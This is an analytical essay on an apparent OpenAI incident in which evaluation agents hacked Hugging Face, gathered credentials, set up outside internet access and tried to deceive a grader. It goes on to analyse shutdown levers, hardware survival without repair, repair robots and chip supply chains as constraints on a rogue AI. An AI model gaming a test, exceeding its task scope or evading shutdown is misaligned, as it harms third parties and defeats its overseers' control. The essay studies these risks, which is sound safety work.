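Very little of this looks like a wish to survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others, and in several cases they did crash or end those runs. The agents also reacted mildly when Hugging Face locked them out. One considered creating a replacement for an expired token but decided to wait. Another thought the errors meant the service was overloaded. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked.

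But in pursuing a test score, the agents collected much of what an agent would need to survive. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to look for access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. They also stored files outside OpenAI and set up several ways to reach the internet. People trying to stop them had to deal with all of this regardless of the motive. The motive would have mattered much more if the agents had understood that a shutdown was under way, because agents that wanted to survive would then have had a reason to resist it.

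### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Some experts objected to how newspapers described the incident. "It's not gone rogue," said Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Woodward thought the agent had done what it was asked to do, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to use "rogue" in a limited sense, for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

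Both spoke in July, before the detailed reports came out, and those reports favour Hobbhahn's view. The instructions limited the agents to one specified flaw in the target software. Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but did it anyway. Woodward is still right that there was no rebellion, since the agents were trying to pass the test they were set.

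The incident is a borderline case under METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had started the agents deliberately and knew that the evaluations were running, but they didn't know about the collective project that the agents had organised. Knowing about the evaluations made shutdown easier, because OpenAI could find most of the agents by looking for ExploitGym runs. If agents had secretly started their own runs, OpenAI would have had no such label to search for.

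Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the incident as a major warning shot, and possibly the last one before it is too late. In a personal assessment written that August, Cotra judged that the incident was more than halfway from the test-cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra also expected that within another six months, frontier agents would be able to keep a covert rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could tamper with the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models. The company would control everything the deployment needed to keep running, but it would go on providing the electricity, chips and credentials because it would not know it had a reason to cut them off.

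"More than halfway" is an impression that nobody can check. This scenario also requires agents to deceive people, and OpenAI found little evidence that the July agents tried to do so, though they did try to deceive an automated grader. Hiding for months from staff who are investigating is much harder, and METR had found agents weak at stealth in the spring. But OpenAI took ten days to notice hundreds of agents that were barely hiding from it. I think this is the best reason to take Cotra's warning seriously, because it suggests that a covert deployment would not need to be especially good at hiding.

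OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", and has since paused some model work and begun building a company-wide system for halting evaluations. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that the company still treats the problem as mostly ordinary, and complains that its technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. That complaint is fair, though OpenAI's blog post from the same day does quote some of it.

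The more ordinary failures were also serious. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely. Without a connection to any other network, the agents could still have cheated, but the consequences would have stayed inside the test and OpenAI could have ended them by switching off the machines. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the environment was neither well isolated nor well monitored.

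### What outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They believe this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI set the terms of their investigation, which stopped at 13 July and excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's response. The investigators could not run the research model themselves or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the investigators were able to disclose any redaction important to their conclusions.

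There was so much material that the team relied for much of the reading on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the original agents had disguised, and all the examples the team found were small, obvious tests.

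These problems make some details of the agents' behaviour uncertain, but there is no doubt that the message board existed and the attack happened, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each have their own records of the intrusion. The evidence about how OpenAI stopped its agents between 19 and 29 July is weaker, because all of it comes from OpenAI. The company says that advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. No independent investigator has published a check of whether the model that staff found on 29 July was the last one.

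## How long computing hardware runs without human repair

OpenAI's agents ran on machines that technicians maintained. An AI system also needs repairs, so people could in principle stop it by refusing to fix its hardware. Timothy B. Lee's argument that AI will keep needing people rests largely on the need for this kind of physical work. How soon a refusal would take effect depends on how often parts break and how much of the damage software can handle.

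### What breaks

Each machine in a data centre has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to *HardwareDx* (2026). *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) lists the main parts of a typical cloud server as at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state drives, six fans, three power supplies and two processors. If 0.1% of memory modules and 0.2% of drives failed each year, rates that Lyu and colleagues call optimistic, about a fifth of servers would have at least one memory or drive failure in six years.

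Meta has published detailed records for AI servers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on 16,384 AI chips (GPUs) stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives similarly detailed records for a later job on about 32,000 chips.

| Cause of the interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
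|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 | 50 |
| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 30 |
| Silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) | 6 | 37 |
| Power supply | 3 | Not listed |
| System cooling | Not listed | 2 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
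| Everything else | 98 | 198 |
| **Total** | **419** | **678** |

With eight chips per server, the Llama 3 job had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The later job had 2.3, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove malfunctioning chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the rate within a single Meta cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over a year, as engineers fixed one kind of fault and another appeared.

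Restarting a server clears many faults, so an interruption doesn't always mean a broken part. Hardware failure rates are more relevant here, and they can also be high. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI systems failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

### What software can fix

Automated software fixed most network-device problems at Facebook without human repair between 1 April and 1 May 2018, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018). It fixed 99.7% of problems in the switches that connect servers within a rack and 99.5% in the switches that connect racks. It fixed only 75% in the core devices that link data centres, because many of these devices ran other companies' software that didn't work with the repair program.

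Half of the repairs turned a network port off and on again, and another third restarted a configuration service. But 4.5% were for failed fans and 4% for devices that had stopped responding. For these, the software only collected the details and alerted a technician, so the near-perfect figures probably include some repairs that a person finished.

Training software also deals with most failures by itself. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, only three needed significant manual intervention. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a program removes suspect machines from a job and replaces them with tested spares that are already running. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on useful work. The program will remove several healthy machines to be sure of removing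 the bad one, rather than wait to identify the exact fault. This keeps the job running but uses up spares quickly unless someone tests the removed machines and returns the good ones.

Software can also keep a damaged server in use. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, normally takes a server offline until a technician has replaced the faulty part, and about 2% of its servers are waiting for repair at any time. Lyu and colleagues built a system that switches off the faulty memory module, drive or fan and keeps using the rest of the server. In simulations of 66 groups of servers over six years, this cut repairs by 50–60%. A technician must still repair a server when its motherboard fails or when more than two parts of the same type have failed. The system does not reduce maintenance of power, cooling or networks.

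Some work that operators call manual needs a person only because nobody has automated it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes failures on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 AI chips. One chip's memory error continued for 17 days during testing because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset it. An AI agent with administrator access could watch for such errors and reset the chip. It would need a robot to replace a fan or clean a fibre-optic connector.

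### Why training stops and serving declines

In synchronised training, thousands of chips each work on part of a batch of data, then combine their results before starting the next batch. If one chip fails, all the others have to wait. If a single server runs for an average time T between failures, a job that needs n servers runs for an average of T/n between failures.

At the rate of interruptions in Llama 3's training, one server would run for about 264 days between interruptions. The job used 2,048 servers, so it stopped about every three hours. Failures of network links also add up across a large job. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would stop within half an hour even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average.

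These stops are usually short, because the software brings in a spare and resumes from the last saved copy, but frequent stops can take up much of a job's time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of its time for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group stops and the others continue training.

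Without repair, a synchronised job faces serious problems only when it runs out of spare servers. Llama 3's training run had about six hardware-related interruptions a day. If one in ten had permanently disabled a server and the job had 100 spares (both figures are invented), the spares would have lasted about 165 days. After that, someone would have had to reorganise the job to run on fewer machines.

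A deployed model is less fragile if each server holds its own copy and answers requests independently. When one server fails, the others keep working and users wait slightly longer. An AI system that has stopped learning could therefore keep operating long after its owner could no longer train a successor on the same machines.

### Two years on the seabed

In 2018 Microsoft sealed several hundred servers in a steel cylinder and left it for two years on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where nobody could open it for repairs. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page gives the servers' failure rate as one-eighth that of a control group on land.

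DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of 855 undersea servers (0.7%) failed over 25 months and eight days, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) on land. The failure rate on land was about eight times as high. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 3 to 24, but the undersea servers clearly did better.

Microsoft suspected that the servers in the cylinder failed less often mainly because it was filled with dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and had no people inside to knock components. Lyu and colleagues also note that repairing one server can interrupt its neighbours. Withdrawing technicians from an ordinary data centre might therefore slightly reduce new faults at first. But the air there would still contain oxygen and moisture, so the land group's loss rate of about 2.9% a year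 is a better guide than the cylinder's.

Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without repair, but weaker evidence about AI data centres, because the cylinder contained no GPUs. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think that power and cooling would be manageable for a large training run on the seabed, and that the optical links would be the main obstacle. Technicians regularly have to reseat or clean these links, and nitrogen doesn't prevent the faults. A government that bought a great many spare links might manage without technicians, but only with long delays.

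The cylinder's own cooling also lasted the full two years. This is encouraging for unattended operation, but it is a single case. Even if a fault stopped such cylinders once a year on average, about one in eight would still run for 25 months without stopping. Natick also depended on people throughout, because its electricity and data came through a cable from the shore.

Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that the project had ended. Its head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, told DCD that "it worked". Teague and colleagues report that many observers blamed the project's end on the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. Microsoft had planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set about every five years.

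### Illustration 5: a thousand servers and no technicians

If each server has the same constant chance of failing, and nobody repairs any, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt),

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the failure rate per year. With 1,000 servers and a rate of 5% a year, 1,000 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 607 are left after ten years. The next table compares that rate with others.

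| Failure rate per year | Where the rate comes from | Left after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | Natick, on the seabed | 993 | 984 | 968 |
| 2.9% | Natick's control group on land | 944 | 865 | 748 |
| 5% | Invented | 905 | 779 | 607 |
| 24% | IBM's AI hardware, lower figure | 619 | 301 | 91 |
| 60% | IBM's AI hardware, upper figure | 301 | 50 | 2 |

The last two rows underestimate how many servers keep working, because they count every failure IBM recorded as the permanent loss of a server. Even so, every row has hundreds of servers still working after two years.

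An operator can prepare for the losses by installing more machines than it needs. At a failure rate of 5% a year, an operator that needs 1,000 working servers after ten years would have to start with about 1,650. *Self-Repairing Disk Arrays* (2015) describes a similar approach for disks, in which arrays have enough built-in spares to need no maintenance during their expected life, unless disks fail at well above 4–5% a year.

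Very large models lose capacity faster if the software can't regroup the servers that still work. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight servers, so 1,000 servers run 125 copies. At a failure rate of 5% a year, 607 servers remain after ten years. If the software can form new groups from them, they can run 75 copies. If the groups are fixed and one dead server disables its whole group, only about 2 copies are left.

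The constant rate is the formula's least realistic assumption. At 5% a year, it predicts that one of the 1,000 servers will still be working after 138 years. *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) instead treats failure as the result of accumulated wear, using a Weibull distribution:

N(t) = N₀ e^(−(t/ψ)^k).

Here ψ sets the typical lifetime and k controls how sharply the failure rate rises with age. Setting k to 1 gives the constant rate again. With invented values of k = 3 and ψ = 10 years, 882 servers are left after five years, 368 after ten and 34 after fifteen. With these values, more servers survive the first few years than at a constant failure rate of 5%, but far fewer last through the second decade.

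### The parts that every server shares

Both formulas also assume that servers fail independently. *Reliability and Survivability Analysis of Data Center Network Topologies* (2015), which models networks that nobody repairs, makes the same assumption and examines links, switches and servers one type at a time. Servers in a real building share cooling, power equipment and connections to the outside world. Many sites also need a steady water supply, and generators need fuel when the grid fails. Losing any one of these can stop every working server at once.

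Cui and colleagues counted more than 63,000 chip errors on Delta in 855 days, but none of them brought down the whole system. Delta had eight system-wide outages in that time, an average of one every 107 days. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from power fluctuations caused by a tornado. Staff restarted the system each time, though an agent with the right access could perhaps have done some of those restarts.

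The closer a faulty device is to the centre of the network, the more it can take down. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of rack switches crash or have a critical error each month. If all these faults were permanent, about 6% of racks would lose their switch in ten years, which a large site could easily tolerate. But in January 2012, one wrongly configured core device cut off an entire Facebook data centre, and engineers took about four hours to close the incident.

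To include shared parts in the calculation, let μ be the yearly rate of unrepaired failures that stop the whole site. The chance that the site is still running after t years is e^(−μt). If such a failure happens once every two years on average (an invented figure), μ is 0.5, and the site has a 37% chance of lasting two years and a 0.7% chance of lasting ten. After ten years, 607 servers may well still work, but they will almost certainly have no power, cooling or network connection.

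Data centres install duplicate equipment in case something fails, but this protection depends on repair. In an invented example, a site has two cooling pumps, each able to cool it alone and each with a 10% annual failure rate. If technicians replace a failed pump within three days, the chance that both are out of action at once at some point in ten years is about 0.2%. If nobody replaces failed pumps, the chance that both fail within ten years is 40%.

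Technicians in a well-run data centre fix most faults while the backup is still working, so users never notice them. Years without trouble are therefore weak evidence of how the site would run unattended. After the technicians leave, it might run normally for months while it uses up its backups one by one.

### What this means for shutdown

Withholding repair is a very slow way to shut down an AI system. The reserve B introduced earlier is, in this case, the time until the first failure that stops the site and that software can't fix. In the example with μ = 0.5, B averages two years, and the site has only about a 4% chance of stopping in the first month. In Palisade's experiments, agents copied themselves to prepared machines in about an hour, so an agent with any realistic way of moving would have ample time to do so.

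People who withhold repair can't choose when the system stops. It might fail on the first day if a pump was already faulty, or it might run for years. If they know which shared part the site needs to keep running, they can stop the system much sooner by switching that part off. Waiting for the part to break makes sense only if they can't reach the controls.

To refuse to maintain a rogue agent's hardware, technicians also have to know which machines it runs on. Like utilities, they normally don't know what software a server is running, so they could keep maintaining the agent's machines by accident.

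Repair matters much more for the kind of system that Cotra and Lee debate, which would have to last for decades without people. Spares and surviving servers might keep it running for the first few years, but not after the shared equipment wore out.

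## Robots that repair data centres and other robots

Human technicians still do nearly all data centre repairs. If robots took over this work, people could no longer stop an AI system by refusing to repair its hardware. Microsoft and Meta have been testing robots for parts of the job. Neither company has shown one that can do all of a technician's work, and every robot they have tested depends on spare parts from factories that people run.

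### Microsoft's self-maintaining data centre

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) sets out Microsoft Research's plan for a data centre whose software directs robots to service and repair its hardware. The paper adapts a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does the repairs |
|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Skilled technicians do everything by hand |
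| 1: operator assistance | Technicians operate automated devices |
| 2: partial automation | Robots do specialised tasks while a person supervises or steers them remotely |
| 3: high automation | Robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision |
| 4: full automation | Robots do every repair without supervision |

In 2024 the team was experimenting between levels 2 and 3, and found even the basic robotics for levels 1 and 2 challenging. They thought levels 3 and 4 would be easier to reach once level 2 worked, but that a whole data centre running this way was many years off. The history of self-driving cars is a reason to doubt the first prediction, since driver assistance was common for years before any car carried passengers without a driver.

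The team started with the network because its links fail often and the usual repairs follow a fixed order. A long link is a fibre-optic cable with a transceiver at each end. Transceivers are small plug-in devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. When a link fails or keeps cutting out, technicians try the cheapest remedy first, then the next one if the fault returns.

| Step | What a technician does | What Microsoft's robots could do in 2024 |
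|---|---|---|
| Reseat | Unplugs the transceiver, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in | A robot arm could do this |
| Clean | Detaches the fibre, then inspects and cleans both the fibre and the transceiver | A second robot could do this |
| Replace the transceiver | Fits a new one | Planned, with the robots carrying spares |
| Replace the cable | Lays new fibre beside and above the racks | Not attempted |
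| Replace the network card or switch | Swaps the whole device | Not attempted |

Reseating is surprisingly effective because it can restore a poor electrical contact and forces the transceiver to restart. Cleaning is harder because a fast link may carry its data over eight fibres in one cable, and a speck of dirt on any of them can cause errors. The cleaning robot inspects all eight fibre cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can. The whole job, including unplugging the transceiver and putting it back, takes a few minutes. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it sends a request for human help.

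Neither machine is humanoid. Hong and colleagues think humanoids are unsuitable for most data-centre tasks because racks are tall and cables are often packed too tightly for fingers. They prefer many small robots that share parts and are each built for a few jobs. A slim gripper also disturbs fewer cables, which matters because moving one can interrupt the link next to it.

### Repairs without a ticket

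Today, when hardware fails, the affected service creates a ticket, a written request describing what needs repair and where it is. A technician then makes the repair. This usually takes days, or hours if the repair is urgent. Hong and colleagues want to cut it to minutes. Reseating a transceiver takes well under a minute, so most of the delay must be waiting.

The proposal would also move decisions about repairs from people to software. In a fully self-maintaining system, the software would schedule the repair, direct the robots and check the result without sending a ticket to anyone. It could also order work on equipment that hasn't failed. If several links on one switch had needed reseating, for example, the robots could reseat all the others during a quiet period.

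*HardwareDx* describes software, already in use at large AI data centres, that diagnoses faulty machines and prescribes the repair. In live tests, the software cut the average repair time by up to 18.3%. Combined with a capable robot, software like this could handle some repairs from the first error message to the final check.

A repair ticket is a weak human check, because the technician who receives it rarely knows what the machine is running. But the technician can ask questions or refuse, and the repair brings a person into the data centre. If robots did the repairs instead, a company that wanted to stop maintaining a rogue agent's servers would have to instruct the maintenance software. That instruction might have no effect if the agent had gained control of the software.

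The same software could also frustrate a planned shutdown. Hong and colleagues suggest that it move work off neighbouring machines before a robot starts a repair, so that an accidental knock does less damage. If an operator tries to stop an agent by booking its server for maintenance, software that treats this as an ordinary repair might first move the agent to another server. In the earlier inequality, the booking provides the warning time W, and the software shortens the replacement time R by finding the agent a new machine.

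Pulling a cable by hand could become harder too. Hong and colleagues envisage level 4 halls designed for density and energy efficiency rather than for people, with any human overseers elsewhere on the site. A technician might then need a robot's help to reach a particular server, though cutting power to the whole hall would still work.

### How well robots handle cables

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a Microsoft robot that reseats transceivers among loose cables. The robot photographs the area with two cameras and builds a three-dimensional model of the cables. It plans a path that pushes some of them aside, then slides its gripper under the transceiver's pull tab and reseats the transceiver.

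In 1,000 simulated scenes, the gripper reached the right position with only the target cable in its grasp 92.6% of the time. The simulation ended at that point, but in 30 trials on real equipment the robot also had to do the reseating, and it succeeded in 25 (83.3%). With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 66% to 93%.

Most of the failures happened at the ends of the switch, where ties hold the cables tightly together, so a second attempt at the same port may fail for the same reason. The tests also used only one row of cables and upright pull tabs, while a full rack can contain hundreds of overlapping cables. A data centre that relied on this robot would still need a technician for its most crowded ports.

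Robots may learn to handle new connectors more quickly from human demonstrations than through hand-programming. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built by the chip company Analog Devices, in which a robot has to pull a fibre connector out of a panel, brush its tip on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The team's earlier hand-programmed system had managed a similar task, but needed reprogramming for changes as small as a connector with a different number of contacts. The new system learned each phase from about 100 demonstrations by a person steering the arm.

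The best version grasped and reinserted the connector in 76% of its trials, compared with 36% for a version with only one camera on the wrist. Every other port on the panel was empty, because the robot's two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work between neighbouring connectors. The result is good evidence that robots can learn the movement cheaply, but it gives little indication of how well they would perform in a crowded rack.

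Microsoft has since worked on the problem of crowded cables. Microsoft Research's *CRAFT* (2023), a project page last updated in October 2026, shows a tool modelled on chopsticks that slides between cables and parts them. One arm holds the gap open while a second plugs in a transceiver. The page also describes a robot removing and replacing every connector on a switch from Nvidia's GB200 system, which links AI chips. It reports a "high success rate" but gives no number. According to Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure*, the group aims for robots to handle hardware from the assembly of a rack to its removal.

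### Meta's trials

Meta is further along in using such robots in its own buildings. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by *WIRED*, which interviewed current and former Meta workers.

| Robot | Where Meta is testing it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 | Swapping network cables |
| Four-wheeled ABB machines with jointed arms | Prometheus data centre, New Albany, Ohio | Reseating components |
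| Kinova Gen3 robotic arm | Site not reported | Turning server power off and on |
| A single mechanical finger | Site not reported | Pressing the power button on Mac minis and similar computers |

The Watney robots are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Meta's older robots, which take inventory, have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Their greyscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about how long the robots take to recharge, and have to move some between buildings by hand.

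Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need. Cabling a whole system is a much bigger job than replacing the connectors on one switch, so this is consistent with Microsoft's demonstration on the GB200 switch. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told *WIRED* that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

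The most widely repeated figure from the investigation, 80%, comes from one unnamed Meta employee. According to TechRepublic, the employee said that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* warned instead that robots could replace 80% of the human roles before long, which is a much stronger claim. Neither claim is based on a measurement. A Meta spokesperson replied that the industry needs "more workers, not fewer".

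Even a clumsy robot can undo a shutdown if its job is to press a power button. A computer that someone turns off at its power button normally stays off until a person turns it on, but software that controls a mechanical finger next to the button could also turn it on. The finger changes little for most servers, because they contain a small management computer that already lets operators switch them on remotely. Unplugging a server's power cable prevents this, unless a robot can plug the cable back in.

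No reported trial involves a robot reconnecting something a person has deliberately disconnected. But maintenance software could easily make that mistake, because a cable someone has pulled out on purpose looks the same as one that has come loose. People therefore need a way to stop the robots as well as the servers, preferably one the servers' software can't override.

### Robots that cope with damage

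A self-maintaining data centre must also maintain its robots. Researchers have spent two decades working on robots that recover from damage, initially by teaching them to work without the broken part.

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson published *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, about a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot moved, compared its sensor readings with the predictions of several candidate models, and chose its next movement to tell the remaining models apart. It then used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a new gait.

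Cully, Clune and colleagues made recovery much faster in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). Before the six-legged robot was damaged, a computer simulated many thousands of ways for it to walk and stored the most promising. Once damaged, the robot tried a stored gait, measured how fast it moved and used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits. It usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked, even with a leg missing.

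These robots kept moving without repairing the damage. A six-legged robot has more legs than it needs to walk, whereas an arm that plugs in fibre-optic connectors has to place them to within a fraction of a millimetre. If one of the arm's joints wears out, changing how it moves may let it get out of the way of other robots, but probably won't let it finish the repair.

Engineers at Columbia University, again including Lipson, have since built robots that add parts to themselves. *Robot metabolism* (2025), by Wyder and colleagues, describes bar-shaped modules that can lengthen, shorten and attach to each other with magnets to form larger robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill more than 66% faster. A robot made this way could replace a dead bar with a working one taken from its surroundings or from another robot. The researchers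 still supplied the bars, complete with motors and batteries.

Walker S2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company UBTech, can change its own battery. In July 2025, UBTech showed it removing a spent battery from its back and fitting a charged one in about three minutes, while a second battery kept it powered. This would address the complaint from Meta's workers about charging time, but the robot still needs a charging station, electricity and new batteries when the old ones wear out.

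### A data centre that robots can service

Data centres have tangled cables that these robots can't handle because engineers designed the buildings for human hands. A data centre in orbit would have no technicians. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) works out what it would take to maintain a one-megawatt data centre in space using robots. The design, by a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, exists only on paper, and its failure rates are assumptions.

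The computers would sit in 200 cartridges, spread over ten spacecraft with an eleventh in reserve. A simple machine, much like the ones that change tapes in an automated library, would pull out a failed cartridge and slide in a new one. Alignment guides and connectors that can be joined without being seen would replace loose cables. Turyshev considers free-form cable routing by autonomous robots still speculative, and recommends making the hardware easy to service instead of waiting for AI that can cope with awkward hardware. A company on Earth could follow the same advice and redesign its racks, and would then need much less skilful robots than the ones Microsoft and Meta are testing.

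The design calls for about 400 robotic operations a year. Only about 70 are repairs after failures or wear, and the rest are planned upgrades and replacements. The work takes 560 to 700 hours of robot time. A robot that works 3,500 hours a year could do it in a fifth of its time, but Turyshev wants at least three or four robots so that the failure of one doesn't stop all maintenance.

The robots also need repairs. Turyshev expects to replace a major robot part, such as a set of joints, a little more than once a year. Fixed arms would repair the mobile robots, and mobile robots would bring parts to the fixed arms. Rails and tow points would let a working robot drag away one that had lost power. If all the local robots failed, a visiting spacecraft could replace them, with astronauts as the last resort. Robots in orbit have replaced batteries and cameras under human control, but Turyshev notes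 that none has repaired a disabled maintenance robot.

Turyshev's reliability target for the first such data centre is far above anything the cable robots have reached. He wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help after the robots have retried it, changed tools and brought in another robot. With 400 operations a year, that is an average of 0.4 a year. If first attempts succeeded 83.3% of the time, as in Microsoft's trials, about 67 of the 400 would fail. Even if the robots fixed nine out of ten of those failures themselves, nearly seven operations a year would need outside help.

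Small failure rates also add up. The robots would carry out 4,800 operations over 12 years. For a 95% chance that all of them are finished, either by the robots or with help from visiting spacecraft and astronauts, the chance that any one operation can't be finished must be below about 1 in 94,000. A system without such help would need robots that are this reliable on their own.

### Illustration 6: four robots that repair each other

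Turyshev gives an example with four robots, each available 95% of the time, where any two are enough for critical repairs. If the robots fail independently, the chance that at least k of n are available is

A = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) a^j (1 − a)^(n − j),

where a is the availability of one robot and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j robots from n. It is easier here to calculate the chance that too few are available. All four are out of action with probability 0.05^4 = 0.000006. Exactly three are out with probability 4 × 0.95 × 0.05^3 = 0.000475. Together these come to about 0.0005, so at least two robots are available 99.95% of the time. The data centre is without enough robots for only about four hours a year.

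Turyshev warns that this is optimistic, because robots share software, tools, rails and power. If a shared fault disabled all four robots for 1% of the time (an invented figure), availability would fall to 0.99 × 0.9995, or about 98.95%, and the four hours of unavailability would become 92. A fifth identical robot would barely help, since the same fault would disable it too. A robot with different software and its own power supply would help much more.

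Designers can also give repair robots a shared weakness deliberately. If all the robots take orders from one control program, people can stop them all by shutting down that program. A designer who removed this dependence to make the robots more reliable would lose this way of stopping them.

The 95% figure holds only if somebody keeps supplying parts. A robot has this availability if, for example, it runs for an average of 19 weeks between failures and takes one week to repair. If the spare parts run out, each failure is permanent. Starting with four working robots, the first failure comes after an average of 19/4 weeks, the second after another 19/3 weeks and the third after another 19/2 weeks. On average, only one robot is left after about 21 weeks.

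Spare parts delay the robots' breakdown. While repairs continue, the four robots together have about one failure every five weeks. If each repair uses one kit of parts, 20 kits last about 100 weeks, and about 21 weeks later only one robot still works. The robots could extend the supply by taking parts from broken robots, but however skilful they are, they can't repair each other indefinitely from a fixed stock.

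### The closure problem

A robot that removes a dead transceiver needs a working one to replace it. The closure problem is that a system can't fully maintain itself unless it can also make all its own parts, the machines that make those parts, and the parts of those machines.

Participants in a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land there, mine the soil and build a copy of itself within about a year. The participants asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needed, in large enough numbers and fast enough. It also needed enough energy, and enough information to direct the work.

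The study estimated that such a factory could make 90–96% of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth as what the participants called "vitamin parts". They expected these to include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but very hard to make. Each new 100-ton factory would need 4 to 10 tons of them. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and Earth would have shipped about 4,000 to 10,000 tons of vitamin parts. Stopping the shipments would end the growth at once, but the factories already on the Moon would keep working until their imported parts wore out.

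Turyshev's orbital data centre is much further from closure because it makes none of its parts. In the central estimate, it receives 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, about a ninth of its own mass. A version a thousand times larger would need roughly 15 to 25 tonnes a day.

Because of this dependence, stopping launches looks like a reliable way to shut the system down, but it would be slow. The design holds 21 spare computer cartridges and assumes that 24 fail each year, so the spares would last ten and a half months on average. The number of working cartridges would then begin to fall, and at the assumed failure rate of 12% a year it would take almost another six years to halve. The real decline would probably be faster, because the planned upgrades would also stop, the hardware would age and shared parts could fail.

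For data centres on Earth, the vitamin parts (those the system cannot make itself) are mainly chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML relies on thousands of suppliers, including the German firm Zeiss for mirrors. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that goes with those chips. Robots already carry silicon wafers around the factories, but people install, adjust and repair the machines. To make its own chips, an AI system would have to replace this whole chain or use older, slower designs that are easier to make.

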